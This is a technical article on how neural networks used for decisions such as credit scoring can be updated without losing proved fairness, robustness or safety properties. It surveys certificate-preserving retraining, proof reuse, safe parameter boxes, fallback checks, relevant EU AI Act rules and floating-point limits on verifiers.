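People who want an update to preserve a network's behaviour may mean that applicants keep their decisions, that decisions stay stable under small changes to a record, or that similar people still get the same decision. An update can break any one of these properties while preserving the other two. The table shows this for the applicant at (0.7, 0.5) with s = 0. The original network approves this applicant and everyone within a Chebyshev radius of 0.1.

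| Update | New score | Same decision as before? | Stable within 0.1? | Same decision if s = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second 0.2 becomes 0.35 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.6 becomes 0.65 | 0.05 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.6 becomes 0.85 | −0.15 | No | Yes | Yes |

With the cut-off at 0.85, the applicant no longer gets the loan, whatever the value of s, so fairness still holds even though both decisions change. Attribute-flip fairness compares two people under the same network and does not depend on what an earlier network decided.

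Local robustness also survives that update, because the new network rejects everyone near the applicant. But a robustness certificate can be stricter than the definition. Pham and Sun's certificates contain a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, including the outputs. For one image of a handwritten 1, the limits put the output for "1" between 2.58 and 2.76 and the output for "0" between −3.70 and −3.45. Any updated network that stays within these limits has to classify the image, and everything close to it, as a 1. Keeping such a certificate for a loan applicant would prevent any update from changing the decision.

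### Should old decisions survive?

An approved applicant may welcome a decision that updates can't change, but preserving decisions also preserves wrong refusals. If the old network wrongly refused someone and a certificate covers the surrounding records, an update that preserves the certificate must keep refusing that person and everyone with a similar record.

*Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) makes this trade-off explicit by correcting a biased model while allowing at most a share p of its predictions to change. If p is zero, the new model makes the same predictions as the old one, so the bias remains.

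The bank from the earlier example approved 70 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's approval rate was 57% of the men's. If the bank may change only ten decisions, it can raise that figure to at most 71%, by approving ten more women. It would have to change at least 30 decisions to make the rates equal.

A developer could try to preserve only the decisions that were right. For loans, this is difficult because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

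Requiring an update to preserve fairness instead of decisions leaves the developer more room to correct the model, such as by moving a cut-off or giving income more weight. The requirement can still preserve a mistake if the definition of fairness was unsuitable. The same bank's correction for its clerks' extra entries breaks attribute-flip fairness, so requiring that property to survive would have prevented the correction.

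### Applicants, buyers and people who validate models

Applicants have the most direct interest in stability when a lender has told them how to get approved, which researchers call recourse. Suppose a lender using the example network refuses an applicant with an education value of 0.55 and tells them to reach 0.6. Two years later the applicant has reached 0.62, but the lender has raised the cut-off to 0.65 and refuses them again.

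The applicant needed a guarantee about the record the lender recommended, such as a promise to approve it for a stated period. Neither individual fairness nor robustness would have helped. The new network is fair, because it refuses everyone with education of 0.62 regardless of s, and a robustness certificate for the applicant's old record would only have preserved the refusal.

The lender could also recommend a record further from the cut-off, though the applicant would then have to achieve more than the current model requires. At education of 0.7 the score is 0.1, so approval survives any update that lowers the score there by no more than 0.1. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, prove a similar result for models that choose between several options. If an update shifts every option's score by at most δ, it can change a decision only where the best option led the next by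 2δ or less.

Pham and Sun point out that a firm that buys a model from an open market or a service provider may be unable to retrain it on all the original data. The firm can fine-tune the model on its own customers' records, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network learned before. The firm can use a verifier to check whether a property verified before the sale has survived. If it has not, the firm may lack the data to restore it without losing accuracy on the kinds of people the seller's data covered.

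The third group with an interest is the people who test a model before a company uses it. Di Gennaro and colleagues, most of whom work at the insurer AXA, argue that organisations spend a lot of time and money on having experts validate their models, and that a large update may force them to repeat the validation. A proof that still holds after the update would spare them part of that work, though they would still have to check accuracy and any property the proof doesn't cover. Di Gennaro and colleagues also warn that inconsistent decisions can reduce users' trust, but the study they cite is about weather forecasts.

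### How often does retraining change a decision?

An update can improve a model on average and still make it worse for many individuals. A negative flip is a case that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) measured negative flips in image classifiers that learned additional categories during an update. Without any countermeasure, 9.2% of test images in the original categories were negative flips on the ImageNet1k dataset and 14.0% on CIFAR100.

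In both cases the new model also made more errors on those categories, so some flips reflect a worse model. In another comparison, the update reduced the ImageNet1k error rate on the original categories from 25.6% to 22.3%, but 6.1% of the images went from being classified correctly to incorrectly, while about 9.4% went the other way. These classifiers choose among many categories, so the rates don't apply to a network that only approves or refuses, but gains and losses can offset each other there too.

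An update can remove a decision's stability while leaving the decision correct, as when the cut-off in the example moves to 0.65. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) calls this a robustness negative flip. A flip is counted when an attack finds a small change that makes the new model misclassify an image, but finds no such change for the old model. These flips occurred even when the new model was more robust on average. But attacks can miss harmful changes, so some of these images may not have been stable under the old model either.

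A model update can also break properties that have been proved. Ordinary retraining broke all 50 robustness properties that Pham and Sun had proved for two image classifiers, but none of the ten fairness properties they had proved for a network trained on census data. They suspect the difference depends on how closely the new data resembled the old.

Decisions about people can change even if the population and the training method stay the same. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on different random resamples of the same training data and compared their predictions for each person. If B₀ models refuse a person and B₁ approve, out of B in total, the person's self-consistency is

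1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

This is the share of model pairs that agree. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly.

About half of the people in COMPAS, the dataset on reoffending, had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For almost a quarter, the models were split nearly evenly. Predictions were more consistent on the census data, where most people scored above 0.9, so at most five models disagreed with the majority. Within that data, predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

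A self-consistency of 0.7 means that an applicant would have a 30% chance of getting a different decision if the lender replaced its model with one trained on another sample, even if nothing about the applicant had changed. Real updates often reuse old data or start from the old weights, which should make changed decisions rarer, but shifts in the population could make them more common. The models studied were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, so neural networks may behave differently.

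Attribute-flip fairness does not prevent this kind of arbitrariness. All 101 models could have the property, and someone with a self-consistency of 0.5 would still have an even chance of either decision at each retraining. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy either, because all the models can make the same mistake. Cooper and colleagues suggest letting several models vote and making no automatic decision when they disagree too much.

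### Declaring in advance what an update may change

A useful update has to change some decisions, but a developer can promise to change them only for certain inputs. Usama and Qadir call this set of inputs a declared change envelope. The developer commits to it before training by publishing a hash, a short code that lets others detect any later change to the declaration. Otherwise, the developer could define the envelope after training to include whatever had changed. The developer also has to report what share of traffic the envelope covers, because an envelope containing every input would allow any change.

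Suppose a lender declares that an update to the example network will affect only applicants with education from 0.6 to 0.65. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 stays within that range. Raising the second 0.2 to 0.35 does not, because it turns approvals into refusals for applicants with s = 1 and education from 0.6 to 0.75. If education is spread evenly, two thirds of these changes fall outside the declared range.

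In November 2026, Usama and Qadir published measurements of how well updates to language models stay within such limits. Their main tests used two open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. They fine-tuned the models on medical questions, on legal questions, or on a policy of filing science and technology news under business. The declared scopes were medical questions, legal questions and the sorting of news by topic.

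| Model and update | Decisions changed inside the scope | Decisions changed outside the scope | Share of all changes that were inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, policy | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama, policy | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

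Across repeated runs of these kinds of update, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared scope, partly because each scope covered less than a fifth of the questions. Numerical noise explains few of the changes, since rerunning the unchanged models with the questions grouped differently altered fewer than 1% of decisions.

Average accuracy can hide such changes. The medical update to Qwen raised accuracy outside its scope by 1.1 percentage points, yet 7.7% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong. The policy update caused more visible damage, which Usama and Qadir traced to the order of the options in the training questions. "Business" was always option C, so the models partly learned to prefer that letter, and more than 80% of the changed answers outside the scope moved to C. Shuffling the options during training reduced the changes outside the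 scope from 21.8% to 7.9% for Qwen.

Penalizing the updated model for departing from the old model's answers on unlabelled questions further reduced changes to decisions outside the update's scope. With this penalty, several kinds of update passed a statistical test showing that at most 5% of those decisions had changed. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it only compares the two models. If no changes appear, 172 questions are enough to certify with 95% confidence that at most 2% of decisions outside the scope have changed.

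This certificate is much weaker than a proof about every input. A limit of 5% would allow an update to change the decision for every member of a group that makes up 4% of applicants. The limits add up, so after four updates with a limit of 5% each, up to 20% of decisions outside all the declared scopes may differ from the original ones. Improvements outside the scope count against the update as much as mistakes do, and a change inside the scope can be unfair without affecting the result. For a small credit network, a verifier could in principle give a stronger guarantee by joining the old and new networks and searching for any possible applicant outside the scope for whom their decisions differ.

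### What does EU law require when a model changes?

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for riskier systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can deny people a loan as examples of high-risk uses. The requirements for such systems address risks including bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply to credit or hiring systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published a quality management standard for high-risk systems but were still working on the other standards, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Companies therefore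 have no finished European standard for how robust a credit model must be or how to demonstrate it.

Other duties already apply, including the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring and its requirement that companies take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that from August banks would still have to tell customers when they used a chatbot. Data protection law also still applies to the personal data in these systems.

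Once the high-risk requirements take effect, an update can trigger a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a system that has already passed one needs another after a "substantial modification". The Commission's *Recital 128* page defines this as a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change in the system's purpose. Retraining is not among the examples, but it could qualify if it might make decisions depend on sex again. A certificate that still held after the update would be evidence that this had not happened, though the legal requirements are broader than any single property.

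The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider, the company responsible for the system, determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The recital describes this learning as automatic adaptation, so it is unclear whether a lender whose staff retrain a model once a year could use the exception. Usama and Qadir note that such a rule depends on evidence that an update changed only what the provider had declared, and their envelopes are meant to supply that evidence. However, the exception covers documented changes to the system and its performance, and does not require the provider to specify a set of inputs.

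Providers of credit and hiring systems carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body, so the company that retrained the model is also likely to be the first to judge whether the change was substantial.

A system already on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the high-risk requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date. It is unclear whether new weights in the same architecture would count as a significant design change. A lender could therefore have a legal reason not to update an old model, even to fix its mistakes. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include those that decide on benefits, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

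A firm that retrains a model it bought may take on the seller's legal role, because the EU AI Act gives a provider's duties to a buyer who substantially modifies a third-party system (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The amended Act then requires the original provider to cooperate, for example by supplying technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. Training data is not on that list, so the buyer could become responsible for a model's fairness without having the data needed to restore it.

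## How can a network be updated without losing what was proved?

The simplest way is to retrain the network and run the verifier again. For one person's record and a small network, the check usually takes seconds. If it fails, the lender has a network that fits the new data but no longer has a certificate, and the verifier doesn't show how to restore it. Researchers have looked for ways to make failure less likely, speed up the second check, and calculate before an update how far each parameter can change without invalidating the certificate.

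### Retraining with the help of the old certificates

Pham and Sun's method for keeping certificates valid is called certified continual learning. Each certificate stores a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, and these hold for all inputs in one certified set, such as the records close to one applicant's. The limits on each layer guarantee the limits on the next, and the limits on the outputs guarantee the property. Pham and Sun compute them with DeepPoly, one of the bound-propagation methods described earlier. Retraining then has four steps:

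1. The developer draws up to ten random inputs from each certified set, labels them with the old network's decisions, and adds them to the new training data. This requires none of the original data. Random inputs don't resemble real ones, so adding too many could distort the network.
2. During training, a penalty applies whenever an input from a certified set pushes a neuron outside its limits. It equals the squared distance from the middle of the limits. If the limits are 1 and 2, a value of 1.9 costs nothing and a value of 2.1 costs 0.36.
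3. After each round of training, the developer checks layer by layer whether the old limits still hold. If they don't, a verifier tries to prove the property afresh, which may succeed with different limits.
4. If the verifier fails too, the developer adjusts the biases of the neurons that break their limits.

The checks and repairs provide the guarantee, because every certificate that remains after them is valid for the new network. The added samples and the penalty guarantee nothing by themselves.

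Developers can also add neurons for a new task. The new neurons receive values from the old ones but send none back, so they can't affect the old neurons' outputs. A further penalty discourages changes to the old weights.

### Adjusting a bias

Suppose a neuron's weighted input, the sum to which it adds its bias b, lies between m and M for the certified set, and the certificate limits the neuron to values between l and u. The neuron stays within its limits if

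l − m ≤ b ≤ u − M.

If a neuron's value must stay between 1 and 2 and its weighted input ranges from 0.4 to 1.1, its bias must be at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and at most 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. Pham and Sun choose the middle value, 0.75, which keeps the neuron's value between 1.15 and 1.85.

If retraining has widened the weighted input to between 0.1 and 1.3, the bias must be at least 0.9 and at most 0.7, which is impossible. A bias shifts the neuron's range without narrowing it, so a range of width 1.2 can't fit between limits that are 1 apart. The limits then have to be relaxed, which is allowed only if the wider limits still guarantee the property. With an upper limit of 2.4, for example, any bias from 0.9 to 1.1 works.

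Pham and Sun use Craig interpolation, a technique from logic, to find which limits can be relaxed. It looks for a weaker condition that still implies the property. They needed it for one network, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network scores five pieces of advice and gives the one with the highest score. The certificate showed that in certain situations the score for "no conflict" was at most 1.75 and the score for another piece of advice was at least 2.04, so the network never advised "no conflict" there. After retraining, no bias could satisfy the old limits for any of the five outputs.

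However, the proof depends only on the gap between 1.75 and 2.04, so it still holds if the "no conflict" score falls further or the other score rises further. Pham and Sun therefore lowered one limit from −3.35 to −6.70, raised the other from 2.39 to 4.77, and found biases that restored the property. The network's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%. When they relaxed the limits further, accuracy dropped steeply.

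If several certificates limit the same neuron, its bias has to satisfy all of them. When no bias can do this, the method drops a certificate, so it doesn't guarantee that every property will be preserved.

### Which certificates survived?

Pham and Sun tested the method on four kinds of network:

- 42 collision-avoidance networks, each with one certified property, retrained on situations that call for different advice
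- a classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, with certified robustness around 25 images
- a classifier of photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset, trained on five kinds of object and then on five others, also with 25 robustness certificates
- a census network with ten fairness certificates, for which sex was the sensitive attribute

Each cell in the table gives the number of certificates that survived, followed by the accuracy after retraining. "Old data" means 20% of the original training data.

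| Retraining method | Collision avoidance (42) | Digits (25) | Photographs (25) | Census (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37, 89.3% | 0, 46.9% | 0, 37.0% | 10, 81.9% |
| Samples from the certified sets | 41, 89.5% | 25, 75.3% | 25, 29.6% | 10, 83.5% |
| Full method | 42, 89.4% | 25, 74.7% | 25, 33.0% | 10, 82.6% |
| Old data, no certificates | 42, 90.8% | 23, 93.0% | 4, 46.8% | 10, 84.1% |
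| Full method with old data | 42, 90.7% | 25, 93.2% | 25, 39.8% | 10, 84.1% |

The full method kept every certificate, but its least computationally demanding step, adding a few samples from the certified sets, preserved 101 of the 102 without any penalty or repair. For the photographs, the full method increased training time only from 7 minutes 26 seconds to 7 minutes 57 seconds. Verification limits the size of the network, as it does for any method that provides a proof.

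Preserving certificates can reduce accuracy, as it did on the photographs. With old data available, the full method kept all 25 certificates at an accuracy of 39.8%, while training on the same data without certificates kept only four but reached 46.8%. Pham and Sun attribute the difference to the penalty, which restricts how the parameters can change.

A network can also keep all its certificates while forgetting most of what it learned. In another experiment, Pham and Sun trained a network on two digits at a time and certified its robustness around 25 images of 0 and 1. All 25 certificates survived four rounds of retraining, but overall accuracy fell to 34.2%. The final network recognised 64% of the zeros, 78% of the ones, and more than 95% of the eights and nines, which it had learned last. It recognised none of the digits from 2 to 7, which no certificate covered. Issuing new certificates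 after each round would have preserved some of the earlier learning. Keeping some of the old data also helped, raising the final accuracy to 89.5%.

### What the census test leaves open

All ten fairness certificates for the census network survived ordinary retraining, so the experiment doesn't show that the method was needed for this network. The experiment used one network of 139 neurons, including inputs and outputs, and ten randomly chosen people. Even if ordinary retraining broke a quarter of such certificates, all ten would survive about 6% of the time.

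The update was also mild. Pham and Sun retrained the network on discriminatory instances that a testing tool generated, and they describe the new data as similar to the old. The result might be different for a lender that enters a new market or whose applicants change after a recession.

Ordinary retraining lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 81.9%, and the full method lowered it to 82.6%. Keeping a fifth of the old data gave 84.1%, with or without the certificates, so this experiment gives a lender that still has its old data no reason to prefer the more complicated method. Pham and Sun did not test robustness certificates on census data, so their results don't show whether such certificates would still hold after an update.

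Like the robustness certificates, these fairness certificates have the drawback that keeping their limits prevents the decision from changing. A certificate that limited the difference between the two scores, as the verifier SABRE does, would leave more room to correct a wrong refusal.

### Checking again with the old proof

A lender that prefers to retrain freely can save time on the second check by reusing parts of the first. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) does this for branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases according to whether a neuron is on or off. Its tool, IVAN, stores the tree of splits from the first proof.

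The tree stays useful because its cases depend on which neurons the verifier split, not on the weights. The final cases still cover every input in the set after any update that keeps the architecture. IVAN starts from those cases and skips the earlier attempts that were inconclusive. If it can't prove one of them for the new network, it splits that case further. The result is exact regardless of the size of the update.

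In Ugare and colleagues' worked example, the first proof uses four splits and computes limits for nine problems. Five of these are final cases, so reusing the tree reduces the calculations to five. IVAN also measures how much each split improved the limits and removes those that helped little, which leaves three calculations.

Other stored facts are harder to reuse after an update. Changing the weights may make possible a combination of on and off neurons that no input could produce before, so Elsaleh and colleagues reuse their stored conflicts only for further questions about the same network.

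The cases from an earlier proof are sometimes guaranteed to be enough for the updated network. If an update changes only the weights of the last layer, the score changes by at most the length of the weight change times the length of the vector of hidden values. For the small network from Ma and colleagues, with the sensitive attribute between 0 and 3, the earlier proof ended in three cases whose lower limits on the score were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The vector of hidden values has a length of at most 9, so the same three cases still prove approval after any change to the two output weights with a length of up to 0.1/9, or about 0.011. Each weight is 0.1, so one of them can change by about a tenth of its value. Ugare and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

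Tests of IVAN mainly used quantised networks, whose weights are rounded to make them run faster. IVAN made checks 2.4 times faster on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for collision avoidance. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The gains shrank as the rounding became coarser. For one digit classifier, the speedup fell from 4.4 with 16-bit weights to 2.0 with 8-bit weights. Retraining on new data can change weights much more than rounding does, so the gains may be smaller.

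*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes an extension of IVAN that ranks the old cases partly by how likely they are to contain a counterexample, which helps it decide which ones it needs to visit.

Another approach stores the limits on a middle layer as a template. If a verifier has proved that every set of values inside the template leads to the right decision, it can stop early whenever a new problem's limits fall inside it. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the benefit. If a proportion ρ of problems fit a template after layer k of L, the new running time as a share of the old is

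1 + overhead − ρ(L − k)/L.

In a five-layer network with a template after the second layer and an overhead of 10%, verification takes 62% as long as it would without templates if 80% of problems fit the template, but 104% as long if only 10% fit. Das and colleagues found that the share of problems that fit varies widely and is low when different problems leave different neurons unstable. Their tool predicts when templates will help and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

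For one census record, reuse would save a fraction of a second. It could save more time on global fairness, because FairQuant took up to eight minutes per census network, and a complete proof with Fairify could take hours. IVAN also works with verifiers that split the inputs, like FairQuant, but Ugare and colleagues did not test it on fairness.

### Finding a region of safe parameters

Even a fast check comes after the update, when the lender has already paid for the training. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, December 2025) proposes proving the property before the update. The method searches for a locally invariant domain, a connected region around the current parameters in which every parameter setting has the required property. Any update that stays inside the region preserves the property, whatever data or training method produced it.

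The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight and bias. The example network shows how it works. Let v and w be the weights that its two hidden neurons give to the sensitive attribute:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + vs) − ReLU(x₂ + ws) − 0.6.

The weights v and w are both 0.2 at first. The applicant with education x₁ = 0.7 and weekly hours x₂ = 0.5 scores 0.1 if s = 0 and 0.1 + v − w if s = 1. The network approves both versions of this applicant as long as w exceeds v by at most 0.1. If only these two weights can change, the largest box centred on their current values that keeps both approvals lets each weight lie between 0.15 and 0.25. In the worst corner, where v is 0.15 and w is 0.25, the score for s = 1 is exactly zero, which still means approval.

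Earlier, an update that raised w to 0.35 broke fairness for this applicant. With the box, if an update takes a parameter outside its range, the developer moves it back to the nearest limit, a step called projection. Here w becomes 0.25, so the score for s = 1 is 0.05 and the network approves both versions of the applicant.

The box also blocks harmless updates. Raising both weights to 0.35 would leave every score unchanged, but projection would reduce both to 0.25.

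### How the search for a box works

Let θ stand for the full list of parameters and φ for a measure of error on one record. For N records, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the region T that solves

maximise size(T), subject to max over θ′ in T of (1/N) Σ φ(θ′, **x**ᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ δ,

where δ is the highest acceptable average error. Finding the exact maximum over T is too hard, so they use interval propagation to compute an upper limit on it. Each record stays fixed this time, while the weights vary. If a weight lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the value it multiplies lies between 2 and 4, the product lies between 0.2 and 1.2.

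The search tries to maximise

size(T) + λ(δ − upper limit on the average error).

The search alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting λ, the penalty for exceeding the error limit. Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search uses the probability of the right class instead. The developer then computes the guarantee for actual accuracy.

The records are only a sample of the people the network will score, so the error limit needs a safety margin. If φ lies between 0 and 1, the error measured over the box must satisfy

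measured error ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

which gives a guarantee for the whole population with probability at least 1 − β. For 95% confidence, the margin is 0.039 with 1,000 records and 0.012 with 10,000. To guarantee an error of at most 20% with 1,000 records, the measured limit must be about 16% or lower. The calculation is valid only if these records played no part in choosing the box, because the search would otherwise favour boxes that happen to look good on them.

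A network that learns several tasks in turn has to stay within the overlap of all their boxes, which can shrink but never grow as tasks are added. If data from the earlier tasks is available, the developer can instead compute a new box for all the tasks together.

### How much can a network learn inside the box?

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs that a network learns one after another. In the easiest version, the network is told which pair the digit belongs to, and all the methods compared learned new digits without forgetting old ones. In the harder versions, the network has to identify the digit without this hint or classify it as odd or even, and every method became less accurate as the number of pairs grew. The boxes performed about as well as methods without guarantees, and they helped preserve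 accuracy on the first pair in the odd-or-even task.

Split-CIFAR does the same with photographs. The researchers trained a large network on the first pair of classes and afterwards changed only its final classification stage. When the task was to tell animals from vehicles, the boxes gave better accuracy than the other methods, but the accuracy they guaranteed was lower than what the other methods achieved without a guarantee. When the network had to name the class, every method performed poorly.

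A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In the example with v and w, a box that lets w rise by 0.09 and v fall by only 0.01 has a smaller area than the square one, but it is better if fitting the new data mainly requires a larger w. In one experiment with two pairs of digits, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair. The researchers used a few examples of the second pair to find the weights that mattered for it, and kept most of the others fixed. This raised average accuracy to 73%, though results varied a lot between runs. Without such examples, the best result was 39%.

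Depth is another limitation. A small range on an early weight grows as it passes through the later layers, so the search tends to give early layers very little room, and in a deep network they can become effectively frozen. Computing the box took about 13 seconds for the digit network, and learning two pairs took 43 seconds in total, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

### What would fairness require?

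The property in these experiments was accuracy, an average that can hide errors concentrated in one group. Usama and Qadir, for example, found that an edit could completely change a model's answers for one group of inputs while its average effect looked limited.

For individual fairness, the error measure has to compare the decisions a person would receive under all values of the sensitive attribute, and the limit has to hold for every person, not just on average. *SafeAdapt*, a successor from April 2026, sets a limit that holds in every case, but for safety rather than fairness. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) study networks that choose actions in small grid worlds, such as one where the network must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. They list every position in which some action is unsafe, and look for a box in which the network chooses a safe action in all of those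 positions.

The search for the box uses the total probability that the network gives to safe actions. If a position has k safe actions and their total probability exceeds k/(k + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1). All the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe. If only one action is safe, the condition is that its probability exceeds one half.

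On a lake of four by four squares, ordinary retraining for a new layout left the network safe in 88% of the old layout's critical positions. A common penalty on changing important weights raised this to 94%, and the box kept it at 100%. All three methods solved the new layout every time. On an eight-by-eight lake, the box slightly reduced performance on the new layout. The box method needs a complete list of critical positions, so it works only if there are finitely many.

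A lender could make a similar list of applicants, with a copy of each record for every value of the sensitive attribute, and require the network to keep its current decision on every record. This would preserve fairness for those applicants, but it would also preserve any wrong refusals among them.

Allowing decisions to change while preserving fairness is harder. Suppose the example network's cut-off, c, can also move. The applicant with education of 0.7 scores 0.7 − c if s = 0 and 0.7 − c + v − w if s = 1. If the box lets c rise past 0.7, the applicant may lose the loan. But if v and w can also differ even slightly, then under some setting in the box the applicant gets the loan for one value of s but not the other. To preserve fairness in this network, a box that lets the sensitive weights vary at all must therefore keep the applicant's decision the same.

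The same problem can rule out a box for global fairness. With the cut-off at 0.6, any difference between v and w changes the decision for somebody with education close to 0.6. Only settings with v = w are fair, and any box that lets v and w vary also contains settings where they differ. If education has only 16 evenly spaced levels and the cut-off lies halfway between two of them, everyone's score is at least 0.033 away from zero. Each weight can then move by about 0.016. So a box for global fairness may exist for whole-number features, but it could be very small.

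For attribute-flip fairness, developers can avoid the search by building the property into the network. Deleting the sensitive attribute from a classifier's inputs guarantees it however the classifier is trained. The majority vote of Mohammadi and colleagues also guarantees it after any update to the network inside the vote. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) applies the same principle to models in biology, proving that a property holds for every permitted setting of a layer's parameters, so training cannot break it.

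### Keeping the old network in reserve

Some methods published in 2026 keep the old network available and let an update take effect only when it passes a check. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, leave the old weights unchanged and add learned corrections to the network's internal values. For each prediction, a checker tests whether the new probability of every class satisfies

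new probability ≥ e^(−H) × old probability,

where H is a limit that the developer chooses. If the checker can't confirm this, the system uses the old prediction.

If H is 0.1, no probability can fall by more than about 9.5% of its old value. With two classes, a decision that the old network made with a probability above about 0.553 can't change. If the old network approved both a woman and an otherwise identical man with probabilities above that level, the new network will approve both too. Closer to the cut-off, one decision could change without the other, so the check preserves attribute-flip fairness only for people whose cases the old network decided with a probability above that level.

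The main tests used networks that classify items partly by the links between them, and others used tabular data. In the main test, at most 0.51% of predictions went from right to wrong, with 95% confidence. The corrected network took 1.42 times as long to run as the old one.

A lender can also compare the two networks statistically before switching. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) accept an update only if they have enough evidence that the new network is no worse than the old one, within a set tolerance, on each of several groups of inputs. Otherwise, they keep the old network. In their tests on images of digits, they kept the old network every time, even when the new one was more accurate on average, because they had too little data to certify it for every group.

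Repeated tests add another risk, because each may approve a bad update by chance. *Pay Only for Disagreement* sets one error budget for the whole series and gives later tests a shrinking share of it. With a total budget of 5% and shares proportional to 1/k², the first three tests get about 3.0%, 0.8% and 0.3%. The 2026 paper proves that this keeps the chance of ever reaching a false verdict within 5%, however many updates follow, provided that each test uses fresh data. Later tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly.

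### The approaches compared

| Approach | Guarantee after an update | Cost | Room left to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified continual learning, Pham and Sun | Every certificate that remains is valid, but some may be lost | Slightly longer training, plus verification | Any change that keeps the certified properties |
| Proof reuse, Ugare and colleagues | An exact verdict on whether the property still holds, given enough time | On average 2.4 to 3.8 times faster than a new proof, mostly for rounded weights | No restriction, but the property may fail |
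| Locally invariant domains, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Every update inside the box has the property | About 13 seconds to find a box for a small digit network | Only what the box allows, which may be little in early layers |
| Checked corrections, Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez | Every prediction stays close to the old one | 1.42 times the running time in the main test | Mainly decisions near the cut-off |

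A lender with a small network and some of its old data would probably do best to retrain on old and new data together and then verify the result. A firm that bought a network without its data could still draw samples from the certified sets, the step that preserved nearly all of Pham and Sun's certificates. A seller needs a stronger guarantee to promise that a property will survive whatever the buyer trains on. It can either build the property into the network or supply a box and require the buyer to stay inside it.

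## When can someone who did not build the model rely on its certificate?

The buyer of a network with a certificate needs to know whether the proof is correct and whether it covers the system that will make the decisions. Applicants and regulators need to know the same things, often without being able to see the network.

### Rounding

As mentioned earlier, many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round each result to a fixed number of significant digits, a format called floating point. This rounding can break a proved property. In exact arithmetic, the example network with the score

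f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.2s) − ReLU(x₂ + 0.2s) − 0.6

has attribute-flip fairness. Now suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits, and an applicant has education of 0.6 and weekly hours of 0.33. If s = 0, the neurons have the values 0.93 and 0.33, the score is 0, and the network approves. If s = 1, the first neuron should have the value 1.13, but the computer rounds it to 1.1. The second has the value 0.53, so the score is −0.03 and the network refuses.

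Real computers keep about 7 digits in the 32-bit format and about 16 in the 64-bit format, so normally only applicants extremely close to the cut-off are at risk. The order of operations also matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to show that rounding can make robustness proofs wrong, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They found inputs that contradicted the results of a complete verifier.

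*No Soundness in the Real World* reports tests of eight verifiers on networks designed to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. None caught every case. Running a verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round. Bound propagation can cover the deployed network if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as that network. This requires the deployed system to always compute in the same order, which parallel processors often don't do.

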